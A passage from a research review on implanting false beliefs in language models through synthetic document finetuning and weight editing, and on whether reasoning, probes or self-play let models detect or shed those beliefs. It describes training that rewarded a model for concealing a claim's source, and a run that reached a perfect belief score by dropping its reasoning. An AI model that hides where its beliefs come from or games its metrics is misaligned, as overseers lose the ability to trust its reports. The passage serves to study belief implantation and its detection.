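A huge relative change need not matter if the direction carries nothing that the model uses. Ren and colleagues call their account a hypothesis that further tests could refute, and the evidence for it varies by method. ROME and MEMIT, a related method for making many edits at once, became much less reliable as the measured distortion grew (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96). For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20 and could easily be due to chance. The theory may explain why some edited models collapse,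 but it explains little about AlphaEdit, the method for which rejection through reasoning is the most plausible explanation.

### What synthetic documents add

Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on the same 24 claims and the same Llama model as SDF, and it did badly throughout. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest, and the edited models seldom used the claim in practical tasks or related reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B isn't a reasoning model, so the edits were weak even without extended reasoning.

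AlphaEdit can store only short statements with a subject and an object, so for the comparison the team broke each universe context into single-sentence facts and rewrote each in that form. A short statement such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the state and the year makes the key less distinct, because AlphaEdit reads the key from the activity at the end of the subject, which also reflects everything before it. Supplying many rewordings of each fact didn't consistently help.

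SDF's success seems to depend more on what the model trains on, and for how long, than on the complexity of the change to its weights. A LoRA adapter's rank limits how complex that change can be, and Slocum and colleagues normally used rank 64. A rank-1 adapter, the simplest possible, did much worse after one pass through the documents, but after ten passes it also produced strong belief.

To measure the effect of variety, the team kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, the corpus consisted only of paraphrases of the universe context. Variety had little effect on answers to direct questions about the claim, but a large effect on answers about its consequences, rough estimates that depend on it, and tasks such as writing code for a smart oven.

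This matters for reasoning because a long trace goes well beyond the original question. A model reasoning about cakes may consider kitchen safety or the wear on a commercial oven. If the corpus was varied, the implanted claim is more likely to have influenced the model's beliefs about those topics too. One model's belief that gravity follows an inverse cube law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Such shifts in neighbouring beliefs, which *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* looks for with probes, can remove a contradiction that the model would otherwise have met while reasoning.

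Consistency had a separate effect. The team started with poor documents that were vague, sometimes inconsistent with the universe context, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had Claude improve them in one way at a time. Making them consistent with the universe context and more direct about its content raised belief substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less. Replacing the people and institutions in the finished documents with famous ones, invented ones or none made no difference. A careful reader would trust a claim more if it came from a well-known institution, so the training doesn't seem to work like weighing testimony.

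Implausible claims also require a larger number of different documents. In another experiment, the team held the amount of training constant but used 2,000 documents repeatedly instead of 40,000 once. Belief in the more plausible claims fell little, but belief in the claim about "ignore" comments fell from 80% to 50%. Perhaps a claim that conflicts with more of the model's knowledge requires documents that address more of that knowledge. A small corpus might also just teach the model the wording of its documents.

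### How far prior plausibility predicts belief

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the plausibility that the unmodified model assigns to a claim predicts how well SDF will implant it. They measured plausibility for each of the 24 claims by having the model rate the claim from 1 (inconceivable) to 10 (true) and by recording the log probability it assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions.

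The log-probabilities predicted belief after training fairly well, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests (r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings were a weaker predictor, so the probabilities evidently capture something about a claim that the ratings don't. That could be a problem for self-correction in a reasoning trace, which depends on what the model writes out.

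The correlation could arise even if models don't remember any facts that contradict the implausible claims. Suppose that SDF multiplies the odds of every claim by 1,000. A claim that starts at 1 to 10 ends at 100 to 1 in favour. A claim that starts at 1 to 10,000 ends at only 1 to 10, so the model still rejects it, but only because its odds started lower.

The correlation also partly reflects claims that would have scored well without SDF because the model already favoured them, including many about events after its knowledge cutoff. A better test would predict the change in belief instead of its final level.

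Slocum and colleagues also gave SDF models a system prompt that argued for the false claim they had been trained on. Belief rose slightly for subtle claims and for events before the cutoff, but fell significantly for egregious claims. Stating a claim explicitly may prompt the model to object to it, much as a critique task led it to reject the inverse cube law that it used in calculations.

### Kimi K2.5 and the invented earthquake

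The case most like self-correction after SDF is an informal observation. A researcher trained Kimi K2.5, a large open model from Moonshot AI, on documents that falsely reported that a magnitude 9 earthquake had destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often mentioned the earthquake in its reasoning and then dismissed it as fiction, for example as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*.

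The model recalled the implanted claim and correctly rejected it, but only because it mistook the claim for something from a film. The memory came from the synthetic documents, which the researcher checked for mentions of fiction, finding nothing obvious.

Kimi's reasoning differs from the weighing of evidence in the odds example. Start again with odds of 9 to 1 for a claim, three intact recollections against it and two rewritten ones in its favour, each worth a factor of 3. The claim ends at

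9 × 3² / 3³ = 3,

or 3 to 1 in favour. If the model decides that the two rewritten recollections come from a film, they no longer count, and the odds become 9 / 3³, or 1 to 3. Recognising one source can thus do more than recalling another fact. The researcher suggests that a model needs a fictional setting into which the claim fits. Disaster films provide one for the earthquake, but there is no obvious equivalent for an oven temperature.

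The researcher now thinks the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was probably too low in these runs. The claim may have been only weakly implanted, so a more strongly implanted version might have survived the same reasoning. The researcher reports no count of the traces and no comparison with a higher learning rate, and saw similar dismissals only occasionally with other invented claims.

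### Does surviving knowledge explain the rejections?

These cases suggest that reasoning leads a model to reject an inserted fact when the model retains related knowledge that contradicts it. A mechanistic edit changes one association and leaves most of the neighbouring facts alone, so nearly everything the model recalls would be intact, and longer reasoning should lead it to reject the claim. SDF with varied documents changes many of the neighbouring facts as well, so the model has less contradicting knowledge to draw on when it reasons for longer.

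Each comparison that supports this explanation has at least one other possible cause:

| Comparison | How it fits the explanation | What else could explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Edited DeepSeek model and SDF-trained Qwen3-32B | The edit leaves the surrounding history and myth mostly alone | Different models and facts, and some edits may never have taken hold |
| Contradictory and compatible images | The contradiction is always available | The evidence comes from outside, and the clearest cases have the false fact in the prompt |
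| Kimi's earthquake and Qwen's cake | San Francisco's survival conflicts with the earthquake in many ways | Low learning rate, a different model, and a film that the earthquake resembles |
| Egregious and more plausible claims after SDF | More existing knowledge conflicts with the egregious claims | Egregious claims start from lower odds |

Surviving knowledge of the truth is not enough to make a model reject a false claim. Qwen3-32B retained the knowledge that 350°F was common advice and kept the false claim anyway. When Slocum and colleagues gave SDF models a conflicting fact directly, the models often accepted both. Surviving knowledge may not always be necessary either, since the DeepSeek model dropped the claim that Dagobert was the father of Eteocles without recalling anything true about him.

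A better explanation would consider the support for the claim as well as the evidence against it. The edited DeepSeek model had almost no supporting information for the inserted name, so even a vague doubt could lead the model to reject it. The SDF models could draw on reasons, examples and supposed experts whatever direction their reasoning took. This would explain Qwen's cake trace, but it remains a guess because no experiment has varied both the support for a claim and the length of reasoning.

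The results on variety suggest a way to test this. Researchers could implant the same claim in two copies of one reasoning model, training one on paraphrases of the universe context and the other on varied documents. Both copies should affirm the claim about equally often when asked directly, but it should have spread much further into the second copy's related knowledge. If longer reasoning then reduced belief only in the copy trained on paraphrases, the difference would come from that related knowledge, not from the initial strength of belief in the claim. If belief stayed flat in both, the problem would more likely be how the model reasons, regardless of what related knowledge remains intact.

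## Whether the model keeps a usable sign that the claim is false

A model can retain knowledge that refutes an implanted claim without having any internal sign that the claim is doubtful. A sign like this, for example a difference in network activity between writing implanted claims and writing genuine facts, would make self-correction much easier. The model could respond to it later in its reasoning without first coming across a fact that contradicts the claim.

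A sign that the claim is false is usable only if it is present while the model writes and affects what the model writes next. Researchers have mostly tested whether the sign is present, which they can do by reading the model's activations.

### Linear probes

For every token it processes, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

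p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the activation, w is the set of weights the probe has learned, and b is a constant. A total of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. Researchers keep probes this simple because a more elaborate classifier might work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model.

Even a simple linear probe can nearly always separate any two groups of training examples, including arbitrary ones, when each activation contains more numbers than there are examples. Activations in large models contain thousands of numbers, so a probe's success is informative only on statements it wasn't trained on.

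Slocum and colleagues trained their truth probes on 200 statements that put a real entity, such as a Colombian airline, into the right or the wrong category. The probes read layer 35 of the edited Llama 3.3 70B at the last token of the answer, and they also worked on other sets of simple true and false statements. The team applied them to multiple-choice questions about the implanted claims, pairing each question once with the true option and once with the false one. A question counted towards the implanted claim only if the probe classified the true option as false and the false option as true.

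The probes classified most false claims implanted with SDF as true and the corresponding reference facts as false, except for the most egregious claims. In the model's activations, the false claims had come to resemble true statements, and the reference facts had come to resemble false ones.

However, prompted models also scored high, although they often gave up the same claims when challenged. A reading of "true" therefore doesn't show that a claim will survive scrutiny. The probe may be measuring whether an answer agrees with what the model would say in that context. The training statements can't separate this from truth, because what the model would say about airlines and plants is nearly always true. If so, the probe's reading mostly repeats what the belief rate already showed.

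The methods diverged when the team added its warning about false fine-tuning to the system prompt and repeated the probe measurements. Measured belief fell more in the prompted models than in the SDF models. The probes were less reliable on short chats than on multiple-choice questions, and often rated the falsehoods as true even in the unmodified model.

### Probes trained to catch implanted claims

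Implanted claims can resemble true statements in general and still be distinguishable from them. Slocum and colleagues therefore searched for any single direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from the truth. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in one model, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had not trained it. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out.

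These probes are called adversarial because their training examples include implanted falsehoods labelled as false, so a probe can use whatever distinguishes them. Without the 20 implanted true facts, a probe could succeed just by recognising that a statement came from recent synthetic documents.

The adversarial probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Probes trained without the implanted true facts could also use signs of synthetic training, and they detected more of the claims about events before the cutoff. They still often classified two of those claims as true, along with all the claims about later events.

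The claims that escape are the most plausible ones, which are poor candidates for self-correction in any case.

The model may retain some evidence that a claim is false even when the test misses it. The test looks for one direction that works across all topics, but the model could instead have a specific memory, such as a news report of the real result in Kansas. That memory would help only with that claim, and the model would first have to recall it.

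A single implanted claim may also usually be harder to detect than these claims were. The team implanted 40 claims in a small model at once, so each may have been implanted less firmly than a single claim would be in a 70-billion-parameter model. In the team's other tests, larger models believed implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller models did.

### Why a detectable difference need not mean disbelief

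Researchers train a probe on statements labeled true or false, and the probe finds a pattern that fits the labels. The model doesn't receive these labels, and its later layers may not use the pattern. A detectable difference between two claims also doesn't have to mean that one is false, since people can often tell a fact they learned last month from one they learned in childhood without doubting either.

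Slocum and colleagues also note that an implanted claim might look different because of accidental details of its training, such as unusual wording. To find out what an adversarial probe was using, they broke down its direction with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They then examined the 20 features most strongly linked to the probe.

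Some of these features did concern falsehood. Features for conspiracy theories, false statements about history and geography, and impossible hypotheticals, such as hitting a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light, all counted against a statement being true. But other features counted in favour of truth because they respond to whatever is normal, statistically typical or cautious. The team suspects that the probe relies on the words of surprise that appear often in the synthetic documents. Such a probe would detect how the documents described the claim rather than whether the model disbelieves it.

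A mark of surprise could still help a model that knew what to do with it. Take again a model with 1,000 beliefs, one of them implanted, and suppose that the mark appears on 80% of implanted beliefs and 2% of ordinary ones. About 20 ordinary beliefs would carry it. The chance that a marked belief is the implanted one is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.02 × 999) ≈ 0.04,

or 4%, compared with 0.1% for a belief chosen at random. This is too low to justify rejecting a belief outright, but it would cut the list of beliefs to check from 1,000 to about 21. The probe experiments don't show that models use any mark in this way.

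Researchers can detect some signs of implanting that the model itself probably cannot. The team measured a small Qwen3 model's average activations on 2,000 samples of ordinary web text, before and after SDF. When they translated the difference into words, many of the words related to the implanted claim, although the web text was unrelated to it. Adding more of this difference to the trained model's activations made it write text like the synthetic documents. This method requires the original model's activations, which the trained model cannot access when it reasons about the claim.

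The probe tests used Llama models that don't write a separate reasoning trace before answering, so the results don't show whether a sign that the claim is false would grow, fade or first appear over hundreds of tokens of reasoning.

### A claim in the prompt and a claim in the weights

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and includes readings of its activations. The researchers, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger, mainly wanted one model that would believe any claim placed in its prompt, because ordinary SDF requires a new training run for every set of false beliefs.

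Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, trains a single model on synthetic documents about many false claims. A tagged section of the system prompt states the claim before each document, and the model learns to write the document that follows. The main version covers 1,025 false claims with around 500 documents each. The researchers also added some documents about true facts, so that the tag doesn't become a sign that what follows is false. At test time, they put a new false claim in the tag and otherwise use the model as a normal chat model.

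They count an answer as belief only if it acts on the claim and neither the answer nor the reasoning trace names the prompt as the claim's source. This excludes a model that writes "the provided facts state that Apple was founded in 1995" in its reasoning trace and then calculates Apple's age from that year. That model is going along with the claim while keeping track of where it came from, which would make the claim easy to drop later.

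Training on more claims made the model more likely to accept new ones. On simple questions, belief in claims it had never seen rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When questions asked for consequences of a claim or for estimates that depended on it, the model trained on 1,025 facts came close to ordinary SDF models in three of the four plausibility categories. The exception was events after the knowledge cutoff, where the model had no memories of its own and tended to attribute the claim to the prompt.

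The larger Qwen3.6-27B went along with about 90% of the claims after training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. It evidently kept better track of the source, which is some reason to doubt that results from an 8-billion-parameter model apply to more capable ones, at least for claims in the prompt. With ordinary SDF, the prompt contains no text for a model to cite.

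### Reading words of falsity

To check whether the models were only acting as if they believed the claims, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words. A model normally turns only its final layer's activations into predictions of the next token. The lens applies a linear map to an earlier layer's activation,

h_final ≈ J_l × h_l,

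where h_l is the activation at layer l and J_l estimates how changes at that layer affect the final one. The model's own output step then converts the result into a ranked list of tokens, which can include words that the model never writes.

The researchers counted how many of the top ten tokens were among 15 English and 35 Chinese terms for falsity, such as "wrong", "mistaken" or "untrue". They averaged the count over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36. The readings in the table come from the end of the tagged section, just after the model had read the whole claim and before the user's question.

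| Model | Statement in the tag | Average number of falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| SDF model | The false claim implanted in it | 0.006 |
| SDF model | A false claim implanted in another SDF model | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF model | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF model | True | 0.010 |

These are average counts, so 0.534 means about one falsity word for every two lists of ten. An SDF model's count for its own claim is about as low as the original model's count for a true statement. Its count for other models' claims is still about 60% of the original model's count for false statements, although the two averages may cover different sets of claims.

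The model still flags other models' claims as false, so the low reading on its own implanted claim does not mean that SDF disabled its response to falsehoods in general. Because that response is nearly absent for the implanted claim, a reasoning model in this state could notice plenty of other errors and still miss the implanted one.

Readings taken while the models wrote their answers showed the same pattern. When a model would have rejected the claim, the researchers had it read an answer written by the prompt-conditioned model, so those readings show how it reacts to a text that assumes the claim is true. They don't show what happens when it reasons in its own words.

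The researchers had fitted the lens to the original model, so it might have stopped working after fine-tuning. They fitted a new lens to each trained model, and the results stayed the same.

In another check, the researchers put a standard collection of false statements in the system prompt, both inside the tag and without it. The original model's readings were 1.46 with the tag and 1.74 without it. In the models with prompt-conditioned training, the readings fell almost to zero with the tag and to between 0.31 and 0.34 without it. The training had therefore removed about 80% of the response even to false statements that it gave the model no reason to believe. Because a low reading can partly reflect a weaker response to falsehoods in general, it is essential to compare the reading for a model's own claim with those for other claims.

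The lens also counts only words that express falsity, so it doesn't test whether the model can still produce the reference fact. Qwen3-32B wrote that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F. A model like that might show no words of falsity while still remembering packet mixes accurately. It seems to lack the signal that would lead it to use that memory against the claim.

### Holding a claim under push-back

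If the falsity reading reflects something that affects behaviour, models should more readily drop claims that produce high readings. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with a short conversation. The user asks whether a claim is accurate, then says it contradicts reliable sources, and finally tells the model that authoritative references state the opposite and that it should correct itself. They counted a model as holding a claim only if it asserted the claim at the start and again after both objections.

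Across 80 claims with four conversations each, the original Qwen3-8B held the false claim in 0.6% of conversations. The prompt-conditioned model held it in 47%, and a version with further training, described below, held it in 55%. In the researchers' main push-back comparison, ordinary SDF models held their claims more often than either. This agrees with earlier results on Llama, where models that were argued with kept claims trained into their weights much more often than claims given in the prompt.

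Across these models, low falsity readings go with firmer belief, but the pattern within each model is less clear. In the prompt-conditioned model, a claim's reading showed no relation to how often the model held it (a rank correlation of 0.03). In the version with further training, the correlation was −0.37, so the model tended to hold claims with higher readings less often. When a claim this version never held is paired with one it held at least once, the never-held claim has the higher reading 79% of the time.

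The missing relation in the prompt-conditioned model may mean only that its readings were all too close to zero to carry information, or it may mean that other factors, such as how readily a model gives in to a confident user, determine which claims survive. The push-back test can't separate these explanations, because the user offers no evidence beyond saying that good sources disagree.

### Training a model not to mention the source

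The further training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns to produce those that earn a reward. A response earned the reward if it acted as if the tagged claim was true and never named the tag or the system prompt as its source. A judge read the whole response, including the reasoning trace, so the training in effect penalised Qwen3-8B for writing down the claim's source, which would have been the clearest reason to doubt it.

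After this, the model cited the prompt less often on questions the training hadn't used, and its belief in the claims rose to the level produced by ordinary SDF on some tests. But the reward was almost the same as the researchers' measure of belief. They warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claims any more than before, and that training against the measure makes its results harder to trust.

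The researchers' failed attempts show that the belief rate can be very misleading. In one early run with a higher learning rate, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and reached a belief rate of 100%. A model that writes no reasoning can't contradict the claim or cite its source, so it gets a perfect score without any evidence of deep belief. To prevent empty reasoning, the researchers first required at least 200 characters, but 95% of the shortest traces that passed reached the answer without much reasoning. They also mixed in ordinary questions and rewarded the model for answering them as the original model would, to stop its reasoning from collapsing.

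This problem is less likely to affect the lens readings because no reward depended on them. The readings were also low before reinforcement learning began, so the penalty for naming the source can't be why they were low.

### Invented minerals and rivers

SDF can also weaken a model's ability to recognise that something is made up. With reasoning off, Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether named things were real or fictional and recorded the probability of each answer. They matched each of 24 invented names, including a mineral called orrenite and an Ondari River, with a real thing of the same type. The separation score is the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for invented ones.

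The original model gave real things a 0.946 probability of being real and invented names 0.008, a difference of 0.938. The 25 ordinary SDF models recognised real things as well as before, averaging 0.963, but gave invented names about a one in three chance of being real (0.343), although each model had learned only one false claim. Their average score was therefore 0.620. With famous fiction such as Hogwarts, the score fell much less, from 0.992 to 0.925. The prompt-conditioned model still scored 0.842 on the invented names.

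This matters for self-correction because synthetic documents are full of invented people and institutions. The context for the Fibonacci claim credits its discovery to a Dr. Elena Marconi, and a model might doubt the claim because it has no other information about her. SDF seems to make such doubt less likely, even about names that never appeared in the documents. Models still recognize known fiction more reliably, which may be why Kimi K2.5 could dismiss an implanted earthquake by connecting it with a film. The test used one-word answers, so a model that reasoned about orrenite might still notice that it can't name anywhere it has been found.

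### Warnings that training does not keep

Experiments in 2026 found that putting a clear warning in every synthetic document mostly doesn't help a model reject the implanted claim, even though the model could later recall the warning along with the claim. The researchers call this negation neglect.

One experiment used synthetic documents about six fabricated claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Several sentences added before and after the text of each document stated that the content was false and that nobody should believe it. The experiment tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger model than those in most SDF experiments, on 50 questions per claim.

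| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |

When the documents were in the prompt, the model mostly took the warnings into account. But training on the same documents had nearly the same effect as training on documents without warnings. Documents without warnings raised belief in the claim by 89.9 points, and adding warnings reduced that increase by only 3.8 points, or about 4%. Repeating the warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference.

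A smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, learned claims as true even when the documents labelled them as fiction or gave them a 3% probability of being true. Its average belief in the claims rose from 12% to above 97% in every version of the test.

Two changes to the documents reduced belief more. When the added text also gave the correct account, naming Noah Lyles as the real winner of the 100 metres, average belief fell to 39.9%. When the documents instead put the denial in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief was 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other.

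The 7% came from documents denying that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was a dentist. The model denied it when asked open questions but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank. The denials had linked the name to the profession. When the training ignored errors in predicting words about dentistry, belief fell to 1.6%.

One possible explanation is the wording of the training sentences. Next-word prediction trains a model to continue text, so a document with separate warnings still trains it to write "Ed Sheeran won", whereas a local denial trains it to write the true sentence. A forum post, *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, describes the problem more generally as a failure to learn a condition. The model should learn that the claim belongs only in documents with a disclaimer, but it can instead behave as though the disclaimer were absent.

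Models can learn that a claim is false if other training data forces them to. The researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on documents about a 2015 eruption of Mount Vesuvius, with repeated warnings that the eruption was false. They also included 150 questions with answers that denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model continued to deny the claim, and it learned to predict the documents as well as it would have without those answers. Even so, when the researchers removed the answers and kept training on the documents, its belief in the claim rose quickly.

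These results mean that a model trained on good evidence that a claim is false may remember little of that evidence when it later tries to correct itself. Kimi didn't clearly dismiss the earthquake as fiction more often when the documents carried warnings. But the results compare training on the documents with reading them, so they don't show whether a long reasoning trace could help a model recall some of the warnings.

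### Disclaimers and pretending

Slocum and colleagues had found a milder version of the same effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They began every synthetic document with a disclaimer saying that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false. Both disclaimers reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. A more conspicuous label, calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better.

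Models easily recognised these documents as false when the team asked them directly whether the documents were trustworthy. The models either didn't use this ability during training or used it without any effect on what they learned.

The disclaimers had more effect on the egregious claims here than the warnings had on the Ed Sheeran claim and the other fabricated claims. The later experiments used different models and a version of SDF adjusted to implant beliefs more strongly, so the size of the effect probably depends on the details of the training.

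Slocum and colleagues found one intervention that prevented the model from believing the claims. They trained it on chats whose system prompt gave the false universe context, said it was false, and told the model to pretend otherwise. When they removed the system prompt and asked their usual questions, the model did not believe any of the claims. Putting the same kind of instruction at the top of documents prevented belief only in egregious claims, although it substantially lowered belief in the others, as measured by Context Comparison.

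The team argues that the instruction to pretend activates a role, and that the training changes how the model plays this role but not what it says in its ordinary character. On this view, the model keeps the true account because it learned the false one as part of the role.

Some of the effect may have a simpler explanation. The system prompt already contained the false story, so the model could produce the training answers by copying from it and had less need to store the story in its weights. An informal test by the negation-neglect researchers supports this. They added a paragraph describing the claim to the user's message, did not train the model to predict that paragraph, and had the model write a whole document in reply. This prevented all belief in the claim, even though the model was not told to pretend.

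Prompt-conditioned SDF fits the same explanation. The tag states each claim before the document begins, and the training ignores errors in predicting the tag. At the learning rate Sutradhar and Roger chose, the model came to accept claims inside the tag, but its belief in the same claims without the tag stayed at the original level. At higher learning rates, it began to believe them without the tag as well. Whether the model stores a falsehood in its weights therefore seems to depend partly on how much it needs to store to predict the text, and on how strongly training updates the weights.

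## Training that could make self-correction more likely

Slocum and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-32B kept its implanted claims partly because of how developers train reasoning models. This training usually rewards traces that reach the right answer to a checkable problem, mostly in mathematics or programming. Questioning whether its own knowledge is reliable brings the model no extra reward unless it changes the final answer. If, hypothetically, a habit of questioning its beliefs corrected one answer in 1,000 but made two right answers wrong, training would weaken the habit, even though the model needs it for the cake question.

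The team thinks developers will probably train future models to question their beliefs, because this would improve the models' judgement. It also considers the possibility that few tasks require models to challenge firmly held factual beliefs, so later training wouldn't strongly select for this skill. The team didn't compare models with different kinds of reasoning training, so its hypothesis remains untested. Qwen may also have had too little intact knowledge left to find fault with the claims, a problem that rewarding doubt couldn't fix.

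The expectation that training will make self-correction more likely depends on a reward that developers can compute. The training must include questions that a model would answer differently if it held the false belief, and the reference answers must come from a source that doesn't share the mistake. Rewards can also discourage doubt. For example, reinforcement learning taught Qwen3-8B to stop naming the prompt as the source of a claim.

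### A model that sets its own exercises

In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) studied which false beliefs a model loses when it trains on tasks it wrote itself. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that hasn't been trained to be a chat assistant. In each round, the model responds to 3,000 requests for short programming tasks, and each usable task gets an answer key. The model then attempts each task eight times, with a short chain of reasoning. The researchers keep the tasks it solves between one and seven times and train it on up to two correct solutions for each. The trained model writes the tasks for the next round.

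The team planted two misreadings. In one, "at most n" means "fewer than n", so among the prices 3, 5 and 7, the model finds only one that is at most 5. In the other, counting starts at zero, so the model gives 7 as the second smallest of those prices.

The researchers planted these beliefs with question-and-answer examples and example programs, not documents. When they planted the beliefs more strongly, the model gave the zero-based answer in almost every sample and the "fewer than n" answer in 92%. Both beliefs are about what an instruction means and, unlike the cake claim, have no supporting history or supposed experts, so the results apply to SDF only by analogy.

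For a task to correct a belief directly, it has to pass three gates:

1. **Generation.** The model has to write a task on which the belief gives a wrong answer. For "at most 5", the list must contain a 5, because otherwise both readings give the same count.
2. **Key.** The answer key has to contradict the belief, and it has to be right if the correction is to lead to the truth.
3. **Passage.** The model has to produce the right answer in at least one of its eight attempts, but not in all of them.

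For the cake claim, the training would need a question about oven temperatures, an answer key that lists 350°F, and a model that still sometimes answers 350°F.

### Who writes the answer key

In one version of the experiment, the answer key came from running the program that the model had written along with the task. The planted model's programs already contained its misreading, although loops of this kind are often considered grounded in reality because a computer produces the answers. In the first round of a strongly planted run, the key matched the "fewer than n" count on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check.

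In another version, a copy of the model from before the falsehood was planted read the same task description and wrote its own program to supply the answer key. A control group trained only on unrelated topics. The table shows the share of samples with the right answer after three rounds, on test lists that contain n.

| Run | Before training | Key from the model's own program | Unrelated topics only | Key from the unplanted model |
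|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first run | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Strong planting, second run | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Weak planting, first run | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Weak planting, second run | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The researchers continued the first strongly planted run for six rounds with the unplanted model's key. The truth rate reached 0.88, and the false reading fell to 0.03.

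Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup nearly guaranteed that the model's own key would fail. The planting examples included programs with the misreading, so running similar programs could hardly expose it. The unplanted model is also an unusually good teacher because the researchers knew it lacked the planted error, so they treat its results as an upper limit. A developer who doesn't know which beliefs are false can't choose a teacher this way.

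The control runs show that a drop in false answers can be mistaken for a partial correction. In the first weakly planted run, the false reading fell from 75% of samples to 61% with no training on the subject, but the truth rate stayed at about 4%. The difference went into answers that fitted neither reading. Excluding those answers, as Slocum and colleagues do with ambiguous ones, gives a better measure, at least here, with a belief rate of about 94% both before and after.

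### A belief that the filter protects

The third gate excludes exactly the beliefs that a model holds most firmly. If the model answers a task correctly with probability p, and its eight attempts are independent, the chance of between one and seven correct answers is

1 − (1 − p)^8 − p^8.

This is about 8% at p = 0.01, 57% at p = 0.1 and 94% at p = 0.3. The filter rejects most tasks that the model almost always gets wrong, however good the key is.

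The zero-based belief shows the effect. At the start of the first strongly planted run, the unplanted model's key was correct on 395 of 428 tasks about the k-th smallest item, but the filter admitted only one task. Over six rounds it admitted 73 such tasks, a few of them with wrong keys, and the belief fell only from 1.00 to 0.96.

In another run, the same belief had fallen to 0.90 by the fourth round, after training on only eight tasks about the topic, two of which had the wrong answer marked as correct. Once the belief began to weaken, the filter admitted 42 tasks in one round and 133 in the next, and the belief dropped to 0.61. The researchers don't know why this happened in one run and not in a closely matched one. The number of tasks admitted in the first round didn't predict how quickly a belief would change.

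The formula is also too optimistic if p is an average. Before training, the strongly planted model was right about "at most n" in 3% of test samples. At p = 0.03, about 22% of tasks should pass. That would be more than 80 of the correctly keyed tasks in the first round, but only nine passed. Perhaps the right answers were concentrated in a few easy cases, or the model's own tasks were harder than the test.

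The researchers suggest drawing more samples but didn't test this. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, a model needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one right answer, and at 0.1% it needs 693. The researchers also suggest hints or a demonstration by a teacher.

The filter would favour SDF claims that the model already sometimes rejects. If a model gives the false answer of 450°F nine times out of ten and the correct answer of 350°F otherwise, more than half of the tasks with a correct answer key would pass. If it gave the false answer 999 times in 1,000, less than 1% of them would pass.

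The first strongly planted run also provides some evidence about whether correcting one belief teaches a model to question others. After six rounds, the model had mostly recovered the meaning of "at most n", but it still gave the zero-based answer almost every time. Nothing suggests that learning the correction taught it to check its other beliefs. The evidence comes from only one small model with short reasoning traces, and nobody rewarded it for expressing doubt.

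### Beliefs that code can contradict

Qwen3-4B-Base also applied some incorrect Python rules that nobody had planted. It rounded 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds halves to the nearest even number and gives 54. It also dropped the fraction when dividing negative numbers, giving −3 for −7 divided by 2, but Python's whole-number division rounds down to −4.

For these beliefs, running a program the model has written gives an independent answer. The model can choose the numbers and the operations, but its beliefs about rounding don't affect how Python rounds. After three rounds of training, false answers on rounding fell from about 61% to 4% in both runs. False answers on division and remainders fell from about 41% to 10% in one run and 6% in the other. In the two control runs, false answers on rounding fell to 37% and 56%, so some of the change can occur without any relevant task.

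The result was much less reliable when the key was the model's own unchecked prediction of the output. The rounding belief rose to 67% in one run and fell to 42% in the other. The predictions were a mix of true answers, answers that fitted the belief, and other mistakes, so they carried some useful information.

A model can therefore correct a false belief through practice if the practice exposes it to evidence that its belief can't alter. For the cake claim, that evidence would come from baking in an actual oven. Such training is more like giving the model a search result than like self-correction, except that the evidence changes the model's weights instead of appearing in the prompt.

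Correcting these two beliefs didn't make the model more careful about a third, that Python would convert the text "3.0" directly into a whole number. Trying this causes an error. The loop didn't target this belief, and the rate at which the model held it rose from 14% to between 19% and 38% in all the runs that trained on Python tasks.

### Corrections that install a new mistake

As the model recovered the meaning of "at most n", it began making a new error. When n was missing from the list, it often counted the next larger value instead. In one answer, it included 17 among the prices that are at most 16.

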